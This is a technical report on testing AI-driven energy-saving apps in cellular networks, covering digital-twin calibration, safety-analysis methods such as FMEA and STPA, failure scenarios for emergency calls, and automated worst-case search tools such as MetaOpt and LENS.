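Several recent studies have compared laboratory models with measurements. *Site-Specific RIS Deployment in Cellular Networks via Calibrated Ray Tracing* (2025) compared signal strength in 70 parts of a city centre, and *SPARC* (2026) compared individual radio paths inside buildings. Zhang and colleagues compared their digital twin's performance figures with those of the network it copied, although that network also ran in software. Each study then calibrated its model by adjusting it to fit measurements.

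| Study | What it compared | Error before calibration | Error after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Site-Specific RIS Deployment in Cellular Networks via Calibrated Ray Tracing* | Average signal strength in each area | Mean −5.69 dB, standard deviation 5.71 dB | Mean −0.32 dB, standard deviation 2.57 dB |
| *SPARC*, indoor factory | Strength of each radio path | 18.74 dB | 4.74 dB |
| *SPARC*, indoor hotspot | Strength of each radio path | 23.12 dB | 5.39 dB |
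| Zhang and colleagues | Network performance figures | 14.4% to 34.9% | 2.7% to 6.5% |

Decibels (dB) are a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is about a factor of two in power and 10 dB is a factor of ten. The uncalibrated city model therefore underestimated signal power by a factor of almost four on average. For the cell-sleep app, underestimating is safer because it only keeps cells awake unnecessarily, whereas overestimating could leave a caller without coverage.

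Calibration removes that accidental caution. If the errors followed a bell curve, the city model would have overestimated the signal in about one area in six before calibration and in nearly half afterwards. Most of the new overestimates would be small, and those above 5 dB would fall from about 3% of areas to 2%. An operator could allow for the small ones by requiring a neighbouring cell's predicted signal to exceed the usable minimum by at least 5 dB. However, the published errors exclude outlying areas, which would probably include a house behind a hill, and an average over an area can hide poor signal at a single doorway.

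The calibration and the check used the same part of the city, so the result is closer to Case 1 than to Case 2. *SPARC* has a stricter check, in which calibration leaves out the measurements from one transmitter at a time. The error rose only slightly, to 4.99 dB in the factory and 5.85 dB in the hotspot. This is encouraging for a new transmitter in a building that engineers have already measured, but it is weaker evidence for a new building.

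Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. *SPARC* attributes them to the three-dimensional scene, because changing material properties by 30% moved the result of each bounce by less than 2 dB, while the measured error per bounce exceeded 19 dB. *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT* (Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) gives materials a larger role.

Their experiment is a good example of hardware in the loop. They measured the radio channel at 20 points in a small laboratory and calculated the same channels by ray tracing. A working 5G base station then communicated with a commercial modem through a channel emulator, first with the measured channels and then with the calculated ones. Everything else stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the modem's signal quality came from the ray tracing. The errors were largest around the furniture. The model treated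 thin cupboards as ordinary wood and a table with metal legs as entirely wooden.

The two explanations partly agree, since a missing metal leg is an error in both the scene and a material. The difference between wood and metal is much larger than a 30% change in the properties of wood. Rauf and colleagues found another cause of error close to the transmitting antenna, where the ray tracer's description of the antenna no longer holds. If a model of a small room with a carefully drawn table can produce such errors, a model of a whole district will contain many more, so operators should take some measurements where an error would matter most.

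A twin can match measurements without correctly modelling what causes them. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted their uncalibrated twin, the error in its performance figures fell from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of its eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, while the others moved away. Many combinations of settings produce the same figures, so a twin can reproduce the network's current performance accurately and still wrongly predict what will happen when a cell enters sleep mode.

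What matters most for a controller is how much worse its decisions turn out in reality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of controllers that learn by trial and error, describes the sim-to-real gap as the performance lost in the move from the simulator to the physical network. In symbols:

gap = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

Here π is the controller's policy, and J is its average score in each setting. A twin that is 2 dB too low everywhere may still rank every cell correctly and do no harm to the controller's performance. If a twin is wrong only in one valley, the average gap may be tiny, but the controller may still lose an emergency call there.

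Studies compare decisions less often than they compare signals. On bursty traffic, Zhang and colleagues' twin predicted that an energy-saving app would save 14.1%, and the app saved 16.6% in the network the twin copied. *CellTwin* (2026) ran the same congestion-control programs over a live mobile network and several emulators, and the emulator that learned from detailed measurements came closest to the live results. In *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025), a controller trained in simulation also worked well on a real Wi-Fi network shared by many devices, though it had one narrow task, choosing when to send a query to a remote computer. Simulation can be good enough for some tasks, but an operator has to establish this for each one.

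*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two main remedies for the remaining difference between the twin and the real network. One is to calibrate the twin with real measurements. The other is to allow for the twin's errors during training, either by treating its settings as uncertain or by using a small set of real examples to correct the bias in a large simulated set. Both need real data from the place being simulated, and such data are scarcest where few people live.

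### One test for every supplier

3GPP considers a new radio feature complete only once it has defined requirements and test cases for the products that support it (Nokia, *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*). For a conventional feature, the tests can use the same signals and pass mark for every supplier's product. *Position Paper* (Kontes, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is difficult for AI.

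A test for all suppliers must work with models that have different designs and inputs, on every type of phone. This favours a simple test that checks only outputs. But suppliers can easily train their models to pass a simple, public test, and such a test covers few of the conditions in which phones operate. The choice of test cases matters more when a tester cannot see inside a model. The test-equipment maker VIAVI made this point at a US government meeting summarised in NTIA/ITS's *AI RAN for 6G* (2026).

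Conversely, a model tuned to Bonn may do badly in a laboratory's standard city and still be the best choice for Bonn. If the laboratory uses data from Bonn instead, it can no longer compare the model fairly with one tuned to Oulu. Kontes and colleagues expect that models tuned to one area will need tests on the device after deployment. For some tasks, such as locating a moving phone, the industry has not agreed on test scenarios.

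Updates make this harder, because a phone that passed with one model may receive another a year later. Nokia considers it almost impossible to test every updated model thoroughly before release and suggests checks on the device that allow only verified models to run. Nokia sells network equipment and benefits from tests its products can pass at reasonable cost, but any supplier would face the same problem.

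Channel compression uses an encoder in the phone and a decoder in the base station, so a laboratory needs a decoder to test the phone. A decoder from the phone's own supplier may fit the encoder better than any base station's decoder would, and one from another source may make a good encoder fail. Alavirad and colleagues discuss writing a standard decoder into the specification. This would treat suppliers equally, but the standard decoder might not resemble those in use.

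A cell-sleep app needs no counterpart in the phone, so its test can be simpler. It could reasonably consist of a common test of the limits that apply everywhere, such as never switching off a coverage cell, followed by a local test with the operator's own measurements. Passing the common test would only make the app eligible for the local one.

### A laboratory gain of 10 to 15%

In October 2026 Deutsche Telekom announced laboratory results for an AI model that runs in the fastest control loop, radio signal processing. Buildings and vehicles distort a phone's signal on its way to the base station, which has to estimate this distortion before it can recover the data. Nokia's commercial 5G software normally makes this estimate with conventional algorithms. In the test, an AI model made it in real time on an NVIDIA computer.

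Typical uplink throughput, the rate at which data travels from phone to base station, rose by 10 to 15% in laboratories in Bonn and Oulu. The gain was larger in more complex radio conditions. These tests are stronger evidence than a simulation because they used commercial software and ran in real time, so a model that was too slow would have failed.

The evidence comes from the companies themselves. Nokia and NVIDIA sell the products involved, and Deutsche Telekom ran one of the two laboratories. Their announcement omits the name of the conventional algorithm used for comparison, a description of the radio channels, the number of runs and any figures for failed connections. A field trial is still to come.

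For an emergency caller, the model's effect on the weakest signals matters most. A phone transmits with much less power than a base station, so the uplink often fails first at the edge of a cell. Better estimation could let a call connect from a place where it previously failed. But a model with a typical gain of 10 to 15% could still do worse than the old algorithm in a few conditions. A safety test would lower the signal step by step and record when calls stop connecting under each method. It would also include kinds of distortion absent from the model's training data.

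### Limits of laboratory evidence

Operators cannot assume that an app will fail as often in service as it does in the laboratory, because the testers chose the scenarios and nobody knows how often each will occur in service. An app that fails in one of 1,000 simulated nights may fail more or less often on real nights. Adding more runs makes the laboratory failure rate more precise but does not remove this problem.

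Laboratory tests also cover only the combinations of equipment in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that, in one open-source 5G system, the base station could report that it had carried out a command while its scheduler stayed unchanged. They also found that the same byte in an acknowledgement had different meanings in two versions of the control protocol. They could find these faults because they connected real software from different sources. A simulator in which commands always take effect would have hidden both. Even so, they could not check an older base station that their laboratory did not have. If the cell-sleep app sent a wake-up command to such a station, the app's records could show an active cell when the caller's phone could not find one.

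Emergency calls are also hard to test from end to end in a laboratory. A laboratory can check that a phone requests an emergency call and that the test network accepts it, but a real call may pass through another operator's network and must reach an answering centre, often through equipment the laboratory cannot copy. The test calls at the canary stage can check these connections.

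## Scenarios designed by network engineers

A laboratory tests only the situations that people give it. For the cell-sleep app, most of these come from engineers who know how cells, links and clocks go wrong. They need a way to turn that knowledge into tests without missing an important case. Safety engineers in other industries have developed two methods that suit network software. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts of a system and work out how each could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis, they go through the commands and work out when each would be dangerous, even if every part works.

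### How each part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of parts or process steps. For each one, a team writes down every way it could fail, the likely causes and the effect on the final outcome. The team then scores each failure mode for occurrence (how often it happens), severity (how much harm it does) and lack of detectability (how easily it goes unnoticed). In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), for example, the occurrence score runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%, and the detectability score runs from less than one chance in 10,000 of missing a failure to more than one in five.

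The cell-sleep app depends on load measurements, a coverage map, a clock, a trained model, a link that carries commands and the cells themselves. If the coverage map is wrong about a house behind a hill, the app may put the house's only usable cell to sleep. On scales from 1 to 10, a team might score this failure 2 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 9 for lack of detectability, since a phone without a cell cannot report the problem.

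Teams commonly multiply the scores to decide what to deal with first:

risk = occurrence × severity × lack of detectability

The wrong map scores 2 × 10 × 9 = 180. Slow data on busy evenings might score 8 × 3 × 2 = 48, so the map rightly ranks first. But if the operator adds an alarm that lowers the map's detectability score from 9 to 2, its total drops to 40, below slow data, although the caller in the house still cannot get through. For an app that can affect emergency calls, it is safer to test every failure mode with the highest severity, whatever its total.

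A trained model needs more entries in the list than ordinary code, because flaws in its data can also make it fail. The medical study groups the causes of a wrong prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, goes through a machine-learning pipeline stage by stage and supplies a template already filled in with failure modes and remedies. For the cell-sleep app, an entry under data collection might be that the data include no nights when a neighbouring cell was out of service.

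FMEA is weakest at finding failures caused by interactions between working parts. The sleep rule in *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* sets a load limit of 50% for both the cell going to sleep and the neighbour that takes over its phones, and accepts a neighbour's signal as weak as −110 dBm. Suppose two cells and the neighbour between them have equal capacity and each carry a 45% load. The rule allows either cell to sleep, but if both do so in the same round, the neighbour faces a load of 135% of its capacity. A list of part failures could easily omit this overload because no part has failed.

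### When each command is dangerous

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of component failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that causes a loss if conditions are bad enough. For the cell-sleep app, the loss is that a caller cannot reach an ambulance, and the hazard is that an occupied place has no usable cell. This hazard can last for hours before anyone there needs help, which gives the operator time to notice and end it.

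Next, the team draws the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. An rApp sends thresholds to an xApp, the xApp sends sleep and wake commands to base stations, and the base stations return load measurements. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems in several case studies, allows a controller to be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. The drawing should therefore also include the operator's energy team as a controller if that team decides how much power the app must save.

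The third step is to ask when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas allow four answers, which form the columns of this table.

| Command | Unsafe if withheld | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if mistimed | Unsafe if held too long or stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Never; the cell only wastes energy | No other cell reaches an occupied house | The cell switches off before its phones have moved | The cell stays asleep after its neighbour fails |
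| Wake | A crowd arrives and the cell stays off | The cell transmits while a technician works at its antenna | The cell wakes after its neighbour is already full | The cell goes back to sleep during a call |

An empty box in such a table prompts a question that might never come up in a general discussion. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues mention an earlier xApp that could switch radio channels off but could not switch them on again when load rose, a gap that the table's second row would have revealed on paper.

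Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe command. The controller may decide wrongly, it may receive wrong feedback or none, its command may never arrive, or the equipment may not carry it out.

The xApp that Kryszkiewicz and colleagues built themselves wakes a sleeping cell when the average load of its neighbours exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% and three neighbours carry 60% each. One fails, and its phones move to the other two, which rise to 90%. If the software counts the failed cell as having no load, the average is still 60% and the sleeping cell stays asleep. If it leaves the failed cell out, the average is 90% and the sleeping cell wakes. One line of code determines which happens, so a test has to establish how the software treats a failed cell.

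The same xApp has a timer to keep cells from flipping on and off. After any cell changes state, the xApp blocks that cell and its neighbours from changing again for a fixed period. This could also block a wake-up if a neighbour fails just after a cell goes to sleep, so an alarm for a failed cell should probably override the timer.

In a USENIX article, Google's reliability engineers describe a similar program outside telecoms. It takes unused computing capacity away from internal services, much as the cell-sleep app takes unused cells out of a network. Its most obvious unsafe command is one that leaves a service with less capacity than it needs. The engineers found that staff had paid plenty of attention to the program's calculations but had understood its usage figures less well. In 2021, a wrong figure led the program to schedule a severe cut to a critical service. The program delayed the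 cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it notified nobody, and the cut then caused a significant outage.

Google's engineers report that they have since used STPA to find hundreds of scenarios across the company's systems, that each analysis takes weeks of engineering time, and that they are now applying the method to Google's internal networks. This is Google's own account and has no control group, so it does not show how many of the scenarios a good design review would have found. Google values the method enough to have built its own training course.

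STPA can also start from the network's users. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* applies it to a fleet of remotely controlled quarry machines that depend heavily on a wireless network. If such a site used a public network, a cell that entered sleep mode at the wrong moment would belong in both the quarry's analysis and the network operator's.

Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* presents STPA as an addition to FMEA, not a replacement. Both methods are useful for the cell-sleep app, where FMEA leads quickly to a faulty clock and STPA to the blocking timer.

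### Eight scenarios for the cell-sleep app

Both methods identify hazards and causes, which engineers still have to turn into tests with a trigger, a measure and a limit. 3GPP's *Concepts and overview* leaves the operator to decide to what extent energy saving may affect coverage, capacity and quality, so the limits below are only examples. All eight tests can run on a simulator or an emulator.

| Scenario | Trigger | Expected failure | Measure | Pass limit |
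|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium empties late | After extra time, 20,000 people leave at 23:40, when nearby cells are asleep | The remaining cells overload and calls fail | Failed call attempts in each minute; time until all nearby cells are awake | Every emergency test call connects; all cells awake within two minutes |
| Neighbour fails while others sleep | A coverage cell loses power at 03:00, one second after nearby cells go to sleep | The timer or the load average prevents a wake-up | Longest time that any address is without a usable cell | Two minutes, wherever a sleeping cell can reach |
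| Stale measurements | Load readings freeze at their 02:00 values while real load rises | The app puts a busy cell to sleep or leaves one asleep | Sleep commands based on old readings | None on readings over five minutes old; all cells awake within 15 minutes of the last fresh reading |
| Clock error | The app's clock runs five hours slow, so that 07:00 looks like 02:00 | The app applies its night policy to the morning rush | Sleep commands outside the permitted hours, by true time | None |
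| Emergency call during wake-up | A phone that only this cell can reach calls at each second of the wake-up | The cell is visible before it can carry a call, or returns to sleep too soon | Time to connect; dropped calls | Every call connects within ten seconds of the cell's first signal; none drops |
| Neighbour on the air without service | A coverage cell loses its link to the core network but keeps transmitting | The app treats it as a usable alternative | Sleep commands that rely on that cell | None; sleeping cells awake within two minutes |
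| Two cells rely on one neighbour | Three adjacent cells each carry 45% load | Two sleep at once and overload the third | Load on the third cell | Never above 80% |
| Steps out of order | The message that moves phones to other cells arrives late | The cell switches off with calls in progress | Calls dropped at switch-off | None |

*A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (Hoffmann, Dryjański and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published test to the stadium scenario, though a milder one. The team ran a cell-sleep xApp and rApp on a commercial emulator with 39 cells laid out from Deutsche Telekom data. The one-hour test started with 160 phones for 20 minutes, increased the number to 390 in four steps over the next 20, and kept it there for the last 20. At low load, the network carried up to 57% more data per unit of energy than with every cell on. As load began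 to rise, the quality score dropped to about 75% and stayed low for about four minutes, until the apps switched enough cells back on to bring it to 96%. Some of the team work for Rimedo Labs, which makes the apps. The team acknowledges that an operator would probably want gentler settings.

Their quality score is the phones' average data rate divided by the requested rate. A score of 75% could mean that every phone received three-quarters of the requested rate, or that a quarter of the phones received no data and the rest received the full rate. The scenarios above therefore count failed calls and addresses that no cell covers.

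*Agentic Open RAN* (2026) includes an emergency phase in its test of radio-control apps and looks beyond average data rates. During that phase, phones at the 90th percentile had 3.2 times the data rate of those at the 10th, compared with 8 times in the baseline. This is useful evidence that the users with the lowest data rates gained, but it does not show whether emergency calls connect.

The clock scenario is worth testing because time is a normal input to these decisions. 3GPP's *Solutions for energy saving* lists permitted hours and load thresholds among the conditions that an operator can set. It also has the base station consider whether the cell that would take over is working. A slow clock can also hide other faults. If the app calculates a reading's age by subtracting its timestamp from the app's own time, a clock that is five hours slow can give a stale reading a negative age, so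 the reading passes a check meant to reject anything over five minutes old. Engineers should therefore test the clock error and the stale measurements together as well as separately.

3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* already includes a rule for emergency calls under a lighter form of energy saving, in which a cell pauses parts of its transmission in a regular cycle. Once the base station recognises an emergency call, the network should ensure that the pauses do not affect it. But a base station can recognise only a call that reaches it, so the rule does not help a phone whose only cell is fully asleep. Waking a cell also takes time. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Saving* (2024) describes four depths of sleep, the deepest of which needs at least a second to switch off and on again, not counting any delay in the app. To avoid some of this risk, an operator could instead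 use an energy-saving mode that can restrict service to groups such as emergency callers, which 3GPP's *Energy efficiency* requires 5G networks to support.

The last scenario in the table comes from the normal switch-off procedure. In *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024), the energy-saving rApp must notify the traffic-steering xApp that it is about to switch off a cell. The xApp helps move the phones to neighbouring cells, and the rApp should switch the cell off only after a message confirms that it is empty. With apps from different suppliers at each end, a late or missing message is quite likely at some point.

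### Incidents, injected faults and a model's mistakes

Engineers can also take scenarios from past incidents. *Emergency calls in danger*, from the European emergency number association (EENA), describes the Australian outage of November 2023, in which over 2,000 emergency calls failed in 12 hours. The sixth scenario in the table is based on the 3G towers that stayed on the air without service during that outage. To reuse an incident, engineers need to identify the state of the network that made it dangerous, because an operator that tests only for the same configuration error will miss a cut cable with the same effect.

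Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose in a test system and observing the result. Engineers can delay a measurement, freeze a counter, drop a wake command, stop a base station or make it acknowledge a command that it ignores. The method suits timing problems because a program can repeat the same fault at every second of a wake-up, which would take a person days. Each run needs a few minutes of normal operation first, so engineers can separate the fault's effect from ordinary variation. Fault injection tests the response to faults that engineers have listed, but it does not measure how often those faults happen.

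A model's own mistakes are another source of scenarios. In *Structured Error Analysis*, an August 2026 article on the IEEE Communications Society's technology blog, Jain argues that telecom teams too often approve a model on a single accuracy figure. Jain, a data scientist at the US operator Boost Mobile, describes several faults that such a figure hides.

A feature may be calculated slightly differently in the training data and the live data. For "mean utilisation over five minutes", for example, the live collector may close its window a few seconds early or treat missing samples differently. This triggers no error, but the model performs worse. In the cell-sleep app, engineers might fill gaps in the training data with the previous reading while the live system fills them with zeros. A busy cell with a faulty counter would then look idle. Jain recommends calculating each feature once for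 both uses or, where that is impossible, running sample cases through both paths and checking that the results agree.

Another is a wrongly defined population. Jain's example is a model that predicts how long equipment will last, trained on the assumption that anything without a decommissioning date still works. Some failed equipment never received a date, so the model treats it as working and predicts lifetimes that are too long. The same mistake would be easy to make with the cell-sleep app. If engineers label every night without dropped calls "harmless", they include nights when a phone had no cell to connect to, and therefore no call to drop. The model would learn to classify the worst nights as safe, and its test score would not fall, because the test labels contain the same error.

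Averages also hide weak areas. In Jain's illustration, a detector that is 94% accurate nationally could be 97% accurate at dense urban sites and 61% accurate at rural ones. These figures are consistent if about one site in 12 is rural. Jain also warns that scores that are too good often mean the inputs contain the answer, and that a model can score well by predicting that rare faults never happen.

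Jain recommends a five-step procedure. The team builds a test set that includes every type of site, hardware and traffic, and keeps a full record of every prediction and error. It then calculates performance separately for each type, groups similar errors to find a common cause, and decides for each group whether to fix it, accept it or avoid using the model in those cases. For the cell-sleep app, each group can become a scenario. If errors cluster at rural cells with gaps in their data, engineers can inject such gaps at every rural cell in the twin. Jain offers professional advice without trial results, but following it takes little effort. Its main limit here is that engineers need to know what really happened to analyse the errors, and the operator's records may not show this.

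### How to judge whether the list is long enough

A team cannot prove that its list of scenarios is complete, but it can look for gaps in several ways. The simplest is to trace every scenario back to an unsafe command and a hazard, as Leveson and Thomas recommend tracing each unsafe command back to a hazard. Any unsafe command without a test is then easy to see. But the check relies on the control diagram. If the team left the traffic-steering xApp out of the diagram, the check would not show that scenarios involving it were missing.

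*A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) builds on an extension of STPA that combines the variables a controller relies on. For the cell-sleep app, six yes-or-no variables might be low load, a working neighbour, fresh measurements, a correct clock, a recent change of state and an emergency call in progress. A simulator can easily run all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. On slower equipment, six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, but they will miss some failures that need three conditions at once, such as a failed neighbour, a recent change of state and an emergency call.

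If two teams list scenarios separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found about half of all scenarios, its 15 imply a total of about 30. The teams have listed 25 between them, so both have missed about five. The estimate assumes that the teams think independently. Engineers with the same training tend to think of the same scenarios, which increases the overlap and makes the combined list look more complete than it is.

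An operator can also withhold a few real incidents from the team writing the list, then count how many the list covers. Or it can add faults to copies of the app, for example by deleting the check on a neighbour's status, and see whether any scenario reveals them. I trust these two checks more than the estimate because they use real or known faults.

Even a good list of scenarios does not give a failure rate. Suppose one app fails only the stadium scenario and another fails only the clock error. Both pass seven of the eight scenarios, or 87.5%. But a stadium may empty late every few weeks, while a five-hour clock error may not occur in ten years, so the first app would fail far more often. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of work for AI in general, in which deliberate attempts to make a system fail identify its failures and field tests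 determine their extent in regular use.

### What experts can and cannot imagine

Engineers test for the failures they can imagine, but a trained model may fail in other ways. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper on teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses, point out that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. Common security flaws in ordinary software, by contrast, tend to come from specific mistakes, such as a wrong access setting. An experienced engineer will think to test what the model does when a neighbouring cell fails, but is unlikely to test whether it puts a cell to sleep whenever three load readings are identical, because no sensible person would write such a rule.

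Experts are useful because they know what causes harm. A program can test millions of inputs, but it measures only what its designers chose, which may not include emergency access. Engineers also know which inputs are physically possible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends mixed teams for this reason, with specialists who can judge real-world effects, and recommends that these teams state early on what the system must never do. For the cell-sleep app, the team should include someone from an emergency answering centre and a field technician who knows which sites lose power in a storm. The paper also acknowledges that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every problem.

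There is little evidence on which approach finds more scenarios. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including FMEA, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more, at a lower cost. In some cases, an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause. These are strong claims from people who develop and teach the method, and the sources they refer readers to are presentations at STPA workshops. The comparisons are also only between expert methods, so they cannot show whether an automated search would have done better than either.

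It would not be difficult to compare engineers' scenarios fairly with an automated search. One group of engineers would write scenarios for an app while another ran a search program on it, using the same simulator and the same number of working hours. Judges who did not know which group had found each failure would count the distinct failures and rate their severity. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a network app. Until someone does, it makes sense for engineers to list the kinds of failure that count as serious, use a program for part of the search, and add each new kind of failure it finds to the list.

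## Automated search for worst cases and tests with an attacker

A search program can find failures that engineers did not think of. It proposes an input, such as one night's load on every cell, runs the cell-sleep app on it, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next input. Engineers decide what counts as harm, but they don't have to guess which combination of events causes it. The best-documented searches test wide-area routing and congestion control, not cell-sleep apps, and several found serious failures in systems with excellent test scores.

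### The performance gap

A raw score makes a poor target for a search. If the program simply looked for nights when callers had no coverage, it would cut the power to every cell and stop there, although no app could have helped anyone on such a night. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, make the same point about network links: an adversary could always "win" by creating a link that carries nothing. Researchers therefore look for the largest performance gap, the difference between the best achievable result and the result of the system under test:

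gap(I) = Q_OPT(I) − Q_SYS(I), for I in X

Here I is an input, and X is the set of inputs that the testers accept as valid. Q_SYS(I) is the quality of the system's decisions on that input, and Q_OPT(I) is the quality of the best possible decisions. In a total power cut both are zero, so the gap is zero too. If nobody can compute the best decisions, testers can compare the system with another controller instead, such as the operator's current sleep rule.

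The choice of Q determines what the search can find. If Q is the energy saved, the program will look for nights when the app wastes electricity. For emergency callers, Q could be the number of addresses with a usable cell. The gap would then be the number of addresses that lost coverage only because of the app's decisions.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from wide-area routing. Microsoft saves computing time with a rule called demand pinning, which sends every small demand (the traffic from one site to another) along its shortest path and runs a slower optimisation only on the large ones. Suppose sites 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row, joined by links that can carry 100 units each, and a longer path from site 1 to site 3 can carry 50.

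| Demand | Size | Carried under demand pinning | Carried under the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 to site 3 | 50 | 50, through site 2 | 50, by the detour |
| Site 1 to site 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Site 2 to site 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The small demand uses half the capacity of each main link while the detour carries no traffic. The gap is 100 units, or 40% of the traffic.

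An engineer can work this out on paper for a few sites, but a network of 100 sites has 9,900 demands. Random tests do not help much either, because if a failure needs three unrelated conditions, each present in 1% of random inputs, only one input in a million will trigger it.

### How much the tester can see

Search methods differ mainly in how much access they need to the system under test.

| Type of search | What the tester needs | Which cell-sleep app it could test |
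|---|---|---|
| White-box | A mathematical description of every decision | A rule with fixed thresholds |
| Grey-box | The source code, or some of the system's internal calculations | An app whose supplier shares its code or model |
| Black-box | A way to run the system and score its output | Any app, including one that the supplier keeps secret |

MetaOpt, built by Namyar and colleagues, is a white-box search tool. It sets up one optimisation problem with two others inside it. The outer problem is to choose the demands, and the inner ones are to compute what demand pinning and the best routing would do with them. Ordinary solvers cannot handle nested problems like this, so MetaOpt replaces each inner problem with conditions that only its solution meets, which leaves a single problem to solve.

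On a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which pinning carried less traffic than the best routing, by 33.9% of the network's total capacity. In these bad cases, small demands travelled over long paths and used capacity that other demands needed. Namyar and colleagues changed the rule to pin a demand only if its shortest path has few links, and the gap shrank by a factor of 12.5. They also tested a packet scheduler that uses a few simple queues to approximate strict priority order, in which emergency traffic often comes first. In the worst sequence they found, the scheduler delayed the highest-priority packet at least three times as long as exact ordering would.

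Writing a mathematical description of a program takes time and expertise, and any mistake in it invalidates the search. *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by starting from the source code. Microsoft's tool *MetaEase* uses symbolic execution to find which inputs lead to each branch of the program. It then adjusts the numbers within a branch in whichever direction widens the gap.

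Both tools give the engineer a bad input without an explanation. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) extends a search such as MetaOpt's to find whole regions of bad inputs. XPlain checks statistically that the rule performs worse on inputs inside a region than on those outside, then shows which of the rule's decisions differ from the best ones. For demand pinning, the operator could learn that the rule performs badly whenever a demand just below the threshold shares a link with several large ones. That is much more useful than a single table of 9,900 numbers. XPlain still needs a model of the rule, and its published results are early and come from small examples.

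### LENS: searching a language model from outside

Operators can query many language models but cannot inspect them, because the models run on their developers' computers. Even with full access, nobody could reduce billions of parameters to a manageable set of equations. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents LENS, a black-box search that needs only a description of valid inputs, a way to run the system and a formula for scoring its decisions.

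To find inputs that a language model handles badly, LENS trains a second AI model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. For traffic routing, the input is a table with one demand for each pair of sites. The second model edits several demands at once. LENS then runs the language model and an exact solver on the new table, and the gap between their results is the reward. Edits that repeatedly widen the gap become more likely. LENS also stores past trials and learns from each one many times, so it needs fewer calls to the language model.

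An ordinary learner often finds the rough shape of a bad input, such as which demands to raise, but then spoils one good value while improving another. LENS avoids this by working in stages. After a broad search, it calculates how much each entry in the table contributes to the gap:

importance of entry i = R(I) − (1/M) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

LENS scores each entry i in the table by subtracting the average of Rᵢⱼ from R(I), where R(I) is the current gap and Rᵢⱼ is the gap after LENS replaces only that entry with the j-th of M valid alternatives. If the gap is 30 units and falls to 12 on average when one entry changes, that entry scores 18. LENS freezes the entries with high scores, continues the search over the others, and repeats the process. With the same search budget, this staged search found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than the version without stages.

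The searching model could also drift towards unrealistic inputs. After each edit, LENS replaces the table with the nearest one that meets the operator's limits, and tests only the replacement. For example, if the operator expects traffic only between nearby sites, LENS sets the demands between distant sites to zero. If only a certain number of pairs may exchange traffic at once, it keeps the largest demands and deletes the rest.

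Alizadeh and colleagues mainly tested LMTE, which uses a language model to help route traffic. LMTE converts recent traffic and link capacities into input for the model, then converts the model's output into the share of each demand to send along each path. They trained it on 20,000 generated traffic tables for the layout of Google's wide-area network, until it was over 99.5% accurate on tables not used in training. They also tested Teal, a learned router without a language model, and LLMCoSolver, a language model that they trained to choose which jobs run on a cluster of 200 processors.

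| System | Result on ordinary test data | Largest gap found without workload limits | Largest gap found within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | Over 99.5% accurate | 57.51% of total link capacity | 15.4% of total link capacity |
| Teal | Over 99.5% accurate | 64.70% of total link capacity | 9.4% of total link capacity |
| LLMCoSolver | Gap of at most 4 units of throughput | Not reported | Over 100 units of throughput |

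For LMTE, neither any single demand nor the total demand could exceed its maximum in the training data. For the scheduler, each input had to stay close to a training example.

If anything, the percentages understate the loss of traffic. Every unit of traffic uses at least one link, so even the best routing cannot carry more than the total link capacity. On the worst table, LMTE therefore delivered at least 57.51% less traffic than the best routing would have, and within the limits at least 15.4% less. Either would mean a serious overload if emergency calls shared the links without priority.

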